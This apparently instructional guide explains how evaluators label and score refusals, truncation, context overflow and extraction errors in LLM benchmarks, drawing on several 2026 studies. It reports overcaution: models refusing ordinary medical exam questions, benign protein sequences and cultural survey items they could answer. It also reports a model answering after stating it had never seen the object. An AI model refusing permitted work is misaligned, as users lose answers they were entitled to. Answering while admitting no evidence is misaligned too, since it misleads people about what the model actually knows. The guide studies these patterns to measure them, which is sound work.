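To report refusals or truncation, an evaluator has to know why each item failed. The evaluator can usually work this out by checking the log's fields in a fixed order, if the log holds the full reply and not only a zero for the item.

| Step | Log fields needed | Possible label |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Transport error | status code, error message | lost |
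| 2. Context overflow | error message, prompt tokens sent and counted, window size, stop reason | overflowed |
| 3. Stop reason | stop reason and its details, output cap, output tokens | cut off, refused, or turn not over |
| 4. Empty text | visible text, output tokens, reasoning tokens | whatever caused the blank |
| 5. Refusal in the text | full text, refusal detector's result | possible refusal |
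| 6. Answer extraction | extracted answer, rule that found it | no answer found |
| 7. Comparison with the key | answer after normalisation, key, score | correct or wrong |

Lost items, overlong prompts and refusals by a classifier are labelled immediately. A response that was cut off, or whose text looks like a refusal, still goes to the extractor because it may contain an answer. A response is labelled "wrong" only if the model finished, did not refuse, and gave an answer that doesn't match the key.

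Running the extractor first would hide some refusals. An extractor that accepts a lone capital letter could mistake the "A" in "A safer approach would be to ask a doctor" for the model's choice.

### Errors and full context windows

A web server returns a numeric status code for each request. According to Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, codes in the 400s and 500s mean the request failed, for example because the evaluator sent too many at once (429) or the server broke down (500). A failed request has no stop reason. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's harness, retries failed requests without limit by default, so a short overload normally delays an item instead of losing it.

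When a response is streamed, the stop reason arrives only near the end, so a connection that drops midway leaves partial text and an empty stop-reason field. The result looks like truncation, but raising the output cap would not help.

Context overflow can appear as an error or as a stop reason. Claude models from version 4.5 onwards can return this stop reason by default, while earlier ones do so only if the request enables it.

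To detect that a server has silently dropped part of a prompt, the evaluator has to compare token counts, but caching can distort the comparison. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.model*, a reference page for Inspect, explains that the input token field excludes tokens the provider had cached. A 10,000-token prompt with 8,000 tokens in the cache is therefore reported as 2,000, which could look as if the server had dropped most of it. To get the full count, the evaluator has to add the two cache fields to the input field or use a newer field that gives the total.

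### Stop reasons in practice

Providers and harnesses use different names for the same event. The table compares the names Anthropic and Inspect use with those in two other lists. *Module finish_reason* on Docs.rs documents the values in OpenAI-style replies, and Transluce's *LLM Output* describes a common format for replies from several providers.

| Event | Anthropic | UK AISI | Docs.rs | Transluce |
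|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished | `end_turn` | `stop` | `stop` | `stop` |
| Output cap reached | `max_tokens` | `max_tokens` | `length` | `length` |
| Context window full | `model_context_window_exceeded` | `model_length` | none | none |
| Blocked or refused | `refusal` | `content_filter` | `content_filter` | `content_filter` or `refusal` |
| Waiting for a tool | `tool_use` | `tool_calls` | `tool_calls` | `tool_calls` |

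An answer can be incomplete even when its status value says it finished. Evaluators can tell the server to stop when the model writes a chosen string, such as "END". Anthropic's API reports this kind of stop with a separate value, but the OpenAI-style `stop` covers both a chosen string and a natural ending. If the string appears mid-reasoning, the OpenAI-style response is logged as a normal finish, and the cut-off answer looks like a wrong one.

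Some stop reasons mean that the model's turn isn't over. Anthropic returns `pause_turn` when a tool on its own servers, such as web search, reaches its round limit, which is ten by default. The harness should send the response back so that the model can continue. If the harness scores the paused text instead, it cuts the response off itself.

IBM lists stop-reason values for a time limit, a cancelled request and an error, but none for a refusal. When a service has no value for refusals, evaluators have to find them in the response text. Refusals that the model writes itself have to be found this way on every service, because they are normally marked as finished responses.

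Agent runs need another field to record which limit ended the whole run. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, has separate values for the provider's cap on one call and for its own limits on turns, output tokens and total tokens. Without that distinction, an evaluator might raise the cap on each call when the run had stopped because it used up its turns.

Inspect can also treat refusals as errors through a setting called `fail_on_refusal`, which is off by default. Turning it on makes refusals hard to overlook, but the evaluator then has to check the error type to avoid counting refusals together with lost connections.

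### Why a refusal can look like an empty success

The status code shows only whether the server handled the request. When a classifier blocks a prompt, the server still returns 200, the code for success, because it received the request, processed it and sent a well-formed reply. In Anthropic's example, the list that normally holds the text is empty, the stop reason is `refusal`, and a separate field gives the category "cyber". AWS shows the same structure for Claude Fable 5 on Amazon's cloud service.

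Code that reads only the text of a response can miss a refusal, because all it gets is an empty string. A sample function in Anthropic's documentation has this weakness. It is meant to continue responses that hit the output cap, so it collects the text and requests more only if the stop reason is `max_tokens`. For a refused prompt, it would return an empty string with no warning.

Refusals are only one source of empty replies, and token counts help to separate them.

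| Stop reason | Tokens in the reply | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | usually none | a classifier blocked the prompt |
| Output cap reached | as many as the cap, almost all reasoning | the response was cut off before the answer |
| Finished | 2 or 3 | the model ended its turn without writing anything |
| Waiting for a tool, or paused | varies | the harness stopped too early |

Anthropic attributes the two- or three-token replies mainly to how the harness formats tool results. If the harness adds a line of text after every result, the model picks up the pattern that the user speaks next and ends its turn. Resending the same messages doesn't help. An evaluator who finds many of these replies in an agent run should check the harness before drawing conclusions about the model.

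### Detecting written refusals

A refusal detector's precision is the share of flagged responses that are refusals, and its recall is the share of all refusals that it flags. A detector that flags ten responses, nine of them correctly, and misses nine other refusals has a precision of 90% and a recall of 50%.

Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, asked 32 models to design toxin proteins and compared three ways of detecting refusals. Two people labelled 200 responses. They agreed on 90.5% and settled the rest by discussion, which gave 94 refusals and 106 other responses. The counts in the last two columns are calculated from the published percentages.

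| Detector | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Refusals missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 77.5% | 93.0% | 56.4% | 41 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 94.0% | 97.7% | 89.4% | 10 | 2 |
| SORRY-Bench judge | 90.0% | 87.0% | 92.6% | 7 | 13 |

The keyword list had 31 phrases, such as "I'm sorry" and "As an AI", and missed most refusals that were worded indirectly. The SORRY-Bench judge is a small open model that its developers trained on human labels. Quan and colleagues chose it over GPT-4o because it could check about 20,000 responses on one graphics card at almost no cost.

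Precision would be much lower on a benchmark with few refusals. Suppose 20 of 1,000 responses are refusals. At the rates in the table, the SORRY-Bench judge would find 18 or 19 of them but wrongly flag about 120 of the other 980 responses. GPT-4o would find about 18 and wrongly flag about 18 others. Plain exam answers may cause fewer false alarms than replies about toxins, but an evaluator would have to check this.

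Missed refusals hardly affect all-items accuracy, since most contain no answer and score zero anyway. Similarly, when Quan and colleagues simulated the judge's errors, their main measure (the share of responses containing a plausible and apparently toxic protein) changed by at most 1.5 points, partly because later checks removed text without a protein sequence.

Answered-only accuracy is far more sensitive to missed refusals. A model with 70 correct answers, 10 wrong ones and 20 refusals has an answered-only accuracy of 87.5%. Keyword matching with a recall of 56.4% would find about 11 of the refusals and count the other 9 as wrong answers, lowering the figure to 78.7%.

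#### Answers that a judge called refusals

Detectors also mistake answers for refusals. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, gave 26 models survey questions about values in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa. They looked for refusals with a phrase search and a small language model as judge. Three people then read 500 responses that the judge had labeled as refusals, and at least two of the three found a substantive answer in 136 of them (27.2%).

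In a typical case, the model wrote that it had no survey data and then gave a number anyway. In other cases, the model declined to offer a personal opinion and then gave a "hypothetical" answer on the requested scale. The judge's precision in the audit was about 73%. Its recall can't be calculated from the audit, because the readers saw no responses that the judge had not flagged.

These errors affected some models much more than others. Zahraei and colleagues measured how much more often each model refused sensitive questions than harmless ones, then corrected the labels with a rule-based screen that had agreed well with the readers. The average difference across all models fell only from 7.3 to 6.2 points, but for FANAR-1.9B, a small Arabic model that writes long, hedged responses, it fell from 20.5 to 1.9. A detector can therefore be accurate enough for estimating the average across models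 and still give a badly wrong figure for one of them.

In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) recommend a third category for responses that combine a disclaimer with an answer, because there are many of them. In one of their datasets, 36 of the 297 non-refusals opened with a statement about being an AI and then answered. On a benchmark with an answer key, running the answer extractor on responses flagged as refusals would find most such cases. Responses with both a refusal flag and an extracted answer are the ones to read by hand.

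#### Two kinds of apostrophe

Kashif and colleagues also found that punctuation can change a result. They asked three small models how to treat Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions, and searched the replies for phrases such as "I can't". Their search pattern used a straight apostrophe, but Llama 3.1 sometimes wrote a curly one, which software treats as a different character, so the search could miss those refusals.

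The original pattern found 71 refusals in one dataset, and the corrected one found 91. All 20 missed refusals were replies about North Koreans. With the bug, the model appeared to refuse prompts about North Koreans 1.15 times as often as prompts about Americans. The corrected ratio was 1.76.

In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) had to fix the same bug for Llama 3.2. Their detector looks for 27 phrases in the first 300 characters of a response. On 240 hand-labelled responses, it had 94% precision and 88% recall, compared with the 56.4% recall that Quan and colleagues measured for a similar method. The two studies used different phrases, prompts and models, so a published recall figure is weak evidence of how well a detector will work on another benchmark.

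### Refusing and not knowing

On a test of knowledge, "I don't know" is a valid response that earns no credit, whereas a safety refusal leaves the model's knowledge untested. The two are easy to confuse by phrase matching because both often begin with an apology.

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) gave models harmful questions together with documents, and distinguished safety refusals from replies that the documents lacked the relevant information. One question asked about a method for causing fatal car accidents. Without documents, Phi-4 replied that it couldn't assist and that the subject was inappropriate. With randomly chosen documents about gardening, it replied that they contained no information on the subject. A detector that looks for "I'm sorry" would flag both replies, although only the first cites safety.

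Indira Saravanan and Fraser used a language model to sort the responses by their stated reason, and its labels matched those of human readers 85% of the time. Sorting by reason is evidently harder than spotting a refusal, and the stated reason may not be the true one. When the stated reason is that the model's documents lack the answer, the evaluator should also check the prompt's token count, because the server may have dropped the relevant page.

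With open models, evaluators can read the probabilities a model gives to each answer option even when it refuses. Zahraei and colleagues did this for survey questions, taking the probabilities at the moment the model began to refuse. On sensitive questions, the answers implied by these probabilities matched the real survey results slightly better than the answers models gave freely, scoring 0.718 against 0.690 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The two averages cover different prompts, and the method is unreliable for any single question, but the result is some evidence that models often refuse questions on which they have usable information.

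### Errors in answer extraction

Even after a response has passed the earlier steps, the extractor can cause a right answer to be scored as wrong. Verma applied three extraction rules to the same 1,319 saved mathematics responses from Qwen3-8B, and the rules failed in different ways. Truncation and refusals were the same each time, so only the rules could change the score.

| Rule | Marked correct | Accuracy | Observed problem |
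|---|---|---|---|
| Take the last number in the response | 1,192 | 90.37% | none reported |
| Take the number after a marker of four hash signs | 1,159 | 87.87% | missed final answers that were not at the marker |
| Look for "answer is", "final answer" or a closing equation, otherwise take the last number | 720 | 54.59% | sometimes took a number from the working |

Verma doesn't claim that the last-number rule is right in general. It would fail on a response that ends with a check or a remark about another quantity, and it can give credit to a cut-off response that happens to stop at the right number.

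The loose rule's mistakes would be the hardest to catch from a log. When a strict rule fails, it often leaves the answer field empty, and an evaluator can count the blanks. The loose rule nearly always returns some number, so its mistakes look exactly like wrong answers from the model. An evaluator can find them only by comparing the extracted answer with the full response, so the log should keep both.

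Comparing the extracted answer with the answer key can also cause errors, because "18", "$18" and "18.0" may all be the same answer. Verma recommends using software that recognises equivalent forms and testing it on hand-labelled responses that include units, intermediate results and bad formatting. Evaluators should also publish how the extractor handles responses with several candidate answers or none.

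### Checking a whole run

Sorting responses one at a time can miss a fault that affects all of them in the same way. Evaluators can expose such faults with control items, whose correct scores they know in advance. For example, the answer key, written out in several formats, should score 100%, while a blank reply and a stock refusal should score zero.

As a control, Quan and colleagues ran three sets of 631 random protein sequences through their scoring software. The toxicity classifier alone classified 57.1% of them as toxic, but none passed the full series of checks. Kashif and colleagues ran refusals through seven tools that score text for bias. One of them, HurtLex, a dictionary of offensive words, flagged every refusal because it split "can't" in two and had "can" on its list. Without that entry, it flagged 21% of the refusals in one dataset and 25% in the other.

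Running a second model on the same items helps show whether a problem comes from the questions or from one model's behaviour. All 154 refusals that Kashif and colleagues counted came from Llama 3.1. Gemma 3 and Mistral refused none of the same prompts, so the prompts did not make refusal unavoidable.

A second model is a weaker check on the harness, because the same fault can affect models by very different amounts. The letter-probability scoring that failed in Verma's mismatched set-up lowered a Qwen model's score by 56 points compared with scoring written answers, but lowered a Llama model's by only 12.6 and a Mistral model's by 1.6. An evaluator who used Mistral as the control would have seen almost no sign of the problem. The Qwen score of 21.1% was a warning, since guessing among four options gives about 25%. Verma suggests reading a small sample by hand for each new family of models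 before the full run.

The reader of such a sample should not know which model wrote a response or how the software labelled it. Dhoka and colleagues had one author label responses from the prompt and response alone. Zahraei and colleagues' readers did not see the judge's reasoning, but they knew it had labelled every response a refusal, which may have influenced them.

The sample's size determines which problems it can reveal. If a fault affects a share f of responses, a random sample of n misses it completely with probability

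(1 − f)ⁿ.

If a fault affects 5% of responses, the chance that a random sample contains no example of it is about 8% with 50 responses and 0.6% with 100. If it affects 1%, a sample of 100 misses it 37% of the time. Evaluators can find rare faults with less reading if they sample separately from the responses labelled refused, cut off, wrong and correct.

Counting refusals and truncations by topic and model can reveal patterns that are not visible in the total. In the other dataset of Kashif and colleagues, the overall refusal rate was 17.5%, but every refusal came from one of the three models, Llama 3.1, which refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. Zahraei and colleagues' instruction-tuned models refused 23.9% of sensitive questions and 12.4% of harmless ones.

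Refusals concentrated in one subject suggest that its content triggers them, while an even spread suggests a cause that all the prompts share, such as the system prompt. If answers are cut off more often on items that usually get longer responses, the output cap is probably too low. In tests with several turns, counting affected conversations is better than counting refused replies, because one false alarm may appear in the log many times. Anthropic warns that a conversation will keep producing refusals if it continues after a classifier's refusal without a reset.

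## Counting, excluding or bounding the invalid answers

After labelling every response, an evaluator must decide how to treat the invalid ones in the score. Let N be the number of items, V the number with a valid answer and C the number of correct answers. When Okonkwo and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5 the 1,273 MedQA questions, it refused 222 and answered 36 wrongly, so V is 1,051 and C is 1,015.

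| Measure | Formula | Fable 5 on MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| All-items accuracy | C / N | 1,015 / 1,273 = 79.7% |
| Answered-only accuracy | C / V | 1,015 / 1,051 = 96.6% |
| Coverage | V / N | 1,051 / 1,273 = 82.6% |
| Lower bound | C / N | 79.7% |
| Upper bound | (C + N − V) / N | 1,237 / 1,273 = 97.2% |

The lower bound assumes that the model would have got every invalid item wrong, and the upper bound assumes that it would have got every one right. The difference between them is the share of invalid items, here 17.4 percentage points. Allowing for sampling error with a 95% confidence limit at each end widens the range to about 77.4% to 97.9%.

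Bounds are sometimes narrow enough to show which model scored higher. On MedXpertQA Text, Fable 5's score is between 57.7% and about 70%, above the 54.6% of GPT-5, the next best model. But on RareBench, the range is 0.4% to 99.7%, too wide to show how well Fable 5 diagnoses rare diseases.

### When exclusion misleads

Excluding invalid items gives the right answer only if the model would have done equally well on them. Let k be coverage, a the answered-only accuracy, and m the accuracy the model would have had on the invalid items. Its accuracy on the whole benchmark would then be

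k·a + (1 − k)·m.

Let k be the share of items with valid answers, a the accuracy on those items, and m the accuracy the model would have had on the rest if it had answered them. Answered-only accuracy is too high by (1 − k)(a − m), and all-items accuracy, which counts invalid answers as wrong, is too low by (1 − k)·m. Answered-only accuracy is therefore closer to the truth whenever m is more than half of a.

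Half of Fable 5's answered-only accuracy on MedQA is 48%. Other models scored high on the questions it refused, which suggests that Fable 5 would have scored above 48% on them too, so answered-only accuracy is the better estimate. For truncated responses, counting them as wrong can be more accurate than excluding them. It gave the right score in *Positions Are Not Facts*, where a higher output cap let more responses finish without adding correct answers.

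Statisticians classify missing data by its cause, in terms that go back to a 1976 paper by Donald Rubin. Data are "missing completely at random" if the cause is unrelated to the items, as when a server drops every hundredth request. They are "missing at random" if the cause depends only on something the evaluator has recorded, such as the subject of the question. The evaluator can then calculate accuracy for each subject and average the results, weighting each subject by its share of the full benchmark. Data are "missing not at random" if, even within a subject, the chance of a missing answer depends on whether the answer would have been right. This happens when a model runs out of tokens because it can't solve the problem, and reweighting by subject won't correct the score.

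Whether a model refuses can depend on the correct answer. In *BioFirewall*, Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) asked language models to judge whether protein sequences were hazardous, using 100 benign sequences and 100 safe stand-ins for toxins. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a verdict on 82 of the benign sequences but only 29 of the stand-ins. Claude Sonnet 5 gave a verdict on 63 benign sequences and 43 stand-ins.

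The published rates imply that Opus 4.8 flagged 11 of 29 toxin stand-ins and cleared all 82 benign sequences, while Sonnet 5 flagged 2 of 43 stand-ins and cleared all 63 benign sequences. The same responses produce four different accuracies.

| Treatment of refusals | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as wrong | 46.5% | 32.5% |
| Excluded | 83.8% | 61.3% |
| Counted as a verdict of "hazardous" | 82.0% | 61.0% |
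| Counted as a verdict of "safe" | 55.5% | 51.0% |

The 83.8% for Opus 4.8 is inflated because three-quarters of the sequences it judged were benign. A judge that called everything safe would have scored 73.9% on the same 111 sequences. Weighting the two classes equally, as in the full set, lowers Opus 4.8's score to 69.0%. Even that score is representative only if the 29 toxin stand-ins it judged were typical of the 100, and it may have refused the most obvious ones. Ali and colleagues conclude that a rate based only on the sequences a model agreed to judge does not measure how well it screens.

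Excluding invalid answers distorts the result for DeepSeek-v4-flash much less in the same test. The model has no verdict for 65 sequences, which the researchers recorded as missing calls, not refusals. These were split almost evenly between the two classes (31 toxin stand-ins and 34 benign sequences), so the model's 80.0% accuracy on the sequences it answered is a reasonable estimate for the full set.

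### Comparing two models on the same questions

A fair comparison of Fable 5 and GPT-5 on MedQA would use only the 1,051 questions that both models answered. Okonkwo and colleagues do not give GPT-5's score on those questions, but their other figures put bounds on it.

1. GPT-5 refused no questions and scored 96.0%, which is 1,222 correct answers out of 1,273.
2. All three other models answered at least 179 of the 222 refused questions correctly (the 215 of Fable 5's misses that all three got right, minus its 36 wrong answers).
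3. GPT-5 therefore answered between 179 and 222 of the refused questions correctly.
4. Subtracting these from 1,222 leaves between 1,000 and 1,043 correct answers on the 1,051 questions that Fable 5 answered.

| GPT-5 on the 222 refused questions | GPT-5 on the other 1,051 | Fable 5 on the same 1,051 |
|---|---|---|
| 222 correct (the most possible) | 1,000 (95.1%) | 1,015 (96.6%) |
| 213 correct (its average rate) | 1,009 (96.0%) | 1,015 (96.6%) |
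| 207 correct | 1,015 (96.6%) | 1,015 (96.6%) |
| 179 correct (the fewest possible) | 1,043 (99.2%) | 1,015 (96.6%) |

GPT-5's accuracy on the matched questions lies between 95.1% and 99.2%. Fable 5's 96.6% is inside that range, so the published figures do not show which model leads. If GPT-5 was about as accurate on the refused questions as on the rest, Fable 5 is ahead by six questions, which could easily be due to chance. The same calculation gives 93.9% to 98.0% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 93.1% to 97.1% for Opus 4.6, so Fable 5's lead over its predecessors is also unproven on this benchmark.

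Fable 5 would have needed to answer 207 of the 222 refused questions correctly to match GPT-5 on the full benchmark. That is 93.2%, slightly below Fable 5's accuracy on the questions it answered.

A matched comparison also changes what the benchmark measures. Fable 5 refused mostly basic-science questions from Step 1 of the licensing exam, so Step 1 questions fall from about 53% of MedQA to 45% of the matched set. A model that is strong in basic science would lose some of its advantage on the matched set.

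With results for each question, an evaluator can calculate the matched scores directly. Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) did this on the same 1,273 questions in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*. They compared, for example, JEV and Luna Decisions, two "decision models", which return a choice with probabilities instead of writing text. JEV alone was right on 60 questions, and Luna Decisions alone on 70.

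The researchers used McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. If the two models were equally accurate, each of those 130 questions would be equally likely to favour either one. A split of 60 to 70 is well within what chance would produce. Luna Decisions refused two questions, one of which JEV answered correctly, so leaving both out raised Luna Decisions' lead slightly, from 0.79 to 0.87 points.

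### Counting invalid answers as wrong

Counting an invalid answer as wrong is most justified when a test measures whether a system delivers a usable answer at the first attempt. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 123 confidentiality agreements. For each agreement, a model had to decide whether the text supported, contradicted or did not mention each of 17 statements, for a total of 2,091 judgments per model.

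Two small Qwen models reasoned before answering, with a limit of 32,768 tokens for the reasoning and answer combined. Qwen-3.5-4B reached the limit before answering on six contracts, and Qwen-3.5-9B on one. Zhang and colleagues scored all 17 judgments on each of those contracts as wrong. They argue that a retry or a higher limit would be a different configuration, with its own quality and cost, and they count the time and tokens used by failed attempts toward each model's resource use. This matches the situation of a user who has to pay for an unfinished response even though it contains no usable contract review.

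They also calculated how much the missing answers could matter. The third column below is the upper bound.

| Model | Missing judgments counted as wrong | Missing judgments counted as right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 74.22% | 79.10% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 79.15% | 79.96% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 82.54% | 82.54% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.44% | 79.44% |
| JEV | 77.38% | 77.38% |

Truncation can't explain why either Qwen model scored below Gemini-3.5-Flash. But it could have determined whether Qwen-3.5-4B ranks above JEV and whether Qwen-3.5-9B ranks above Claude Haiku 4.5. Six truncated responses out of 123 moved the score by up to 4.9 points because each response held 17 judgments.

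Zhang and colleagues made an exception to this rule when they measured how often a model changed its answer to the same question asked in a different way. For this measure, they used only pairs in which both answers were valid. A missing answer is a failure, but it doesn't show that the model changed its answer.

Counting every unanswered question as wrong rewards guessing. *Seeking in Space* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) tested 23 models on questions about real rooms. Each model moved from one photograph to the next to find the objects it needed, and it could reply that it could not determine the answer. That reply was correct for about 6.5% of the questions, because the researchers had removed every view of a needed object.

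| Model | Answerable questions attempted | Score on those attempted | Unanswerable questions declined | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 79.2% | 0% | 74.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 60.8% | 87.1% | 84.1% | 55.1% |

Opus 5.5 had the highest overall score of all 23 models, and Terra had the highest score on attempted questions. In 37.4% of its runs, Opus 5.5 wrote that it had never seen an object and then answered anyway. Answering is sensible under this scoring rule because a guess sometimes earns credit and declining an answerable question never does.

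Declining for lack of evidence is a valid response, unlike a safety refusal, but both enter the score calculation in the same way. Ranking models by their accuracy on answered questions alone would instead reward declining, because a model could rank higher by attempting only the questions that were easy for it. Liu and colleagues recommend reporting a model's willingness to decline separately from its score.

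### Leaving a model out of the ranking

Liu and colleagues score a truncated response as unanswered. If more than 15% of a model's responses in one setting are truncated or lost to context overflow, they mark that score, leave it out of the ranking, and do not use it to calculate differences between settings.

The rule applies to each setting separately, so a model's sound results can be kept when others are excluded. Gemma-4-31B lost 29.5% of its runs to context overflow when it explored the rooms itself, and only that score was excluded. Qwen3.5-4B's score for questions without images was kept, since 5.1% of responses were truncated, but its score for questions with 40 random photographs was excluded because 41.9% were truncated.

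This is a good way to keep readers from mistaking a token limit for a lack of ability, and the marked scores remain in the table. But a single threshold doesn't account for how far apart the models are. When the researchers showed each model the shortest route past all the evidence, 12.0% of Qwen3.5-4B's responses were truncated, so it stayed in the ranking with 40.3%, although its upper bound is roughly 52%. GLM-4.6V-Flash scored 42.7% with no truncation, so the order of these two models is unknown even though the rule ranks both.

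In the same setting, the rule excluded Qwen3.5-9B, which scored 33.9% with a third of its responses truncated. Its upper bound is about 67%, far below Claude Opus 5.5's score of 85.6%. The bounds are therefore enough to rank it below Opus 5.5, a result that is lost when the model is excluded.

A 15% threshold would remove Fable 5 from the rankings on four of Okonkwo and colleagues' medical tests (MedQA, PubMedQA, PathVQA and RareBench) but keep it in the rankings on both MedXpertQA benchmarks.

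### Treating a block as an answer

In some classification tasks, a blocked response resembles one of the possible answers. In *Harm or Humor*, Sharshar, Elgendy and colleagues (2026) asked models to label jokes as harmful or safe. Google's Gemini models sometimes returned empty responses because of content restrictions, and the researchers counted these as "harmful".

This choice makes sense for content moderation. A website that uses Gemini to screen jokes could hold back any joke that Gemini refuses to process, just as it would one that Gemini labels harmful. Sharshar and colleagues also consider a missed harmful joke the more serious error. The BioFirewall results give the idea some support, since Opus 4.8 refused 71% of the toxin stand-ins and 18% of the benign sequences. Its refusals separated the two classes better than its verdicts did, although a screen that blocks 18% of harmless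 work would be hard to use in practice.

Counting a block as an answer can give a model credit for judgments it never made, especially if most items belong to the class the block is assigned to. Of the 1,202 videos in the humour benchmark, 1,037 are harmful. If blocks count as "harmful", a model that returned nothing would score 86.3% on the videos and be credited with finding every harmful one. On the text jokes, where the classes are nearly equal, it would score 51.2%.

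Sharshar and colleagues also report macro-F1, which weights the harmful and safe classes equally and penalises both missed items and false alarms. The silent model would score only about 46% macro-F1 on the videos.

Gemini's published recall (the share of harmful jokes it labelled harmful) limits how much the rule could have helped it. Gemini 3 Pro's recall on English images with implicit harm was 10.5%, including any empty responses counted as harmful, so blocks can have contributed at most 10.5 points. They could have contributed much more on explicitly harmful English images, where its recall was 61.3%.

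A blocked response doesn't naturally correspond to any answer in a question with options A to D. It also can't be marked wrong on a test that has no right answers, such as *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026). *GYROval* measured cultural values by giving 20 models scenarios with two legitimate courses of action. A model's score is the share of its responses that favour one side.

Suppose a model chooses one side in 45 of 100 two-choice scenarios, chooses the other in 35 and refuses to answer 20. Counting the refusals in the denominator gives 45% for the first side, so the model appears to lean slightly towards the other. Excluding them gives 56%, so it appears to lean towards the first. The bounds are 45% and 65%, so we can't tell which side the model prefers.

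### Publishing several versions of a score

An evaluator can use more than one convention. Freyer and colleagues published several versions of their MedQA results for 28 model configurations. When a response failed or had no readable answer, they sent the same request again up to ten times and kept the first valid answer, right or wrong.

- The first-attempt score counts every initial failure as wrong.
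- The main score uses the first valid answer and counts a question as wrong only if no attempt produced one.
- The matched comparison uses only questions with a valid answer from both models.

Of the 35,644 initial results, 240 failed, and retries recovered 225 of those. The failures were unevenly spread, with at least 78 coming from the open model GLM-5. Retries raised its score from 89.71% to 94.97%, a gain of 67 questions, and 11 more questions stayed unanswered because every attempt was truncated. Its score after retries therefore lies between 94.97%, if all 11 are counted as wrong, and 95.84%, if all are counted as right.

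The choice between first-attempt scores and scores after retries affects the study's main comparison, between decision models and models that write text. On first attempts, GLM-5 was less than a point ahead of the best decision model, Luna Decisions, at 88.92%. After retries, it was almost six points ahead. The first-attempt gap is more relevant to a clinic whose software makes one call per question, and the gap after retries is more relevant to one whose software retries automatically.

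Retries also take time and money, but Freyer and colleagues calculated cost and speed from the final attempt only. If GLM-5 used up its 16,384-token limit and then answered on the second try, the comparison includes only the second call. Counting the cost of failed attempts, as Zhang and colleagues do, gives a buyer a better estimate of the total cost.

The two refusals by Luna Decisions arrived as 502 server errors. An evaluator who drops every item with a server error would have excluded them as lost connections. The same two questions failed in all three of the model's runs, which suggests that their content was the cause.

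### Omitted and not-reached questions in school tests

Educational testers distinguish two kinds of blank answer. A student "omits" a question by skipping it and answering a later one. Questions after the last one the student answered are "not reached", usually because time ran out.

The US National Assessment of Educational Progress treats questions a student did not reach as if the student had never been given them. It gives a skipped multiple-choice question partial credit equal to the chance of guessing correctly, which is a quarter of a point with four options. The psychometrician Frederic Lord proposed this kind of partial credit in 1974, reasoning that a student who skips a question could have guessed.

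Until 2012, PISA, the international survey of 15-year-olds, counted not-reached questions as wrong when it estimated students' proficiency. Since 2015 it has treated them as not administered, but it still uses how many there were as information about the student.

Quarter credit for Fable 5's 222 refusals on MedQA would add 55.5 points and raise its score to 84.1%. That score is probably still far too low, because Lord assumed that a student who left a blank did not know the answer, whereas a safety classifier can block a question that the model would have answered easily. Quarter credit fits a truncated multiple-choice response better, since a model forced to answer at the cap could guess.

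Treating truncated responses as questions never asked, as the school rule does for not-reached questions, would usually be too generous. A student fails to reach a question largely because of its place in the test, so the missing questions are not necessarily the hard ones. An output cap, by contrast, applies to each question separately and cuts off the responses in which the model reasons longest.

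In a preliminary test, Zhang and colleagues stopped GPT-6-Astra at a spending limit after 293 of 360 planned requests. None of the 293 had failed. They excluded the other 67 when calculating its accuracy because the model had not caused them to be missed. But all 67 concerned two of the ten contracts, so the researchers also left the result out of their comparison with models that had finished.

### What to report

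Official guidance, such as the guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, already asks for the safeguard settings, but a reader who wants to recalculate a score under another convention also needs the counts. Evaluators should fix the main convention before they see any results, since they could otherwise pick the one that favours a particular model, and then publish:

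- the number of items, valid answers and correct answers, with separate counts of truncated, overflowed, refused and lost responses;
- all-items accuracy, answered-only accuracy and the two bounds;
- the output cap, context window, reasoning effort, safeguard and fallback settings, and the date of the run;
- the rule for retries, how many each model needed, and the cost of failed attempts;
- the rate of invalid answers by subject and, in classification tasks, by correct label;
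- for each comparison between two models, their scores on the questions both answered, and how many of those only one got right;
- the outcome of every item for every model, as Freyer and colleagues provide, so that others can make the comparisons the evaluator left out.
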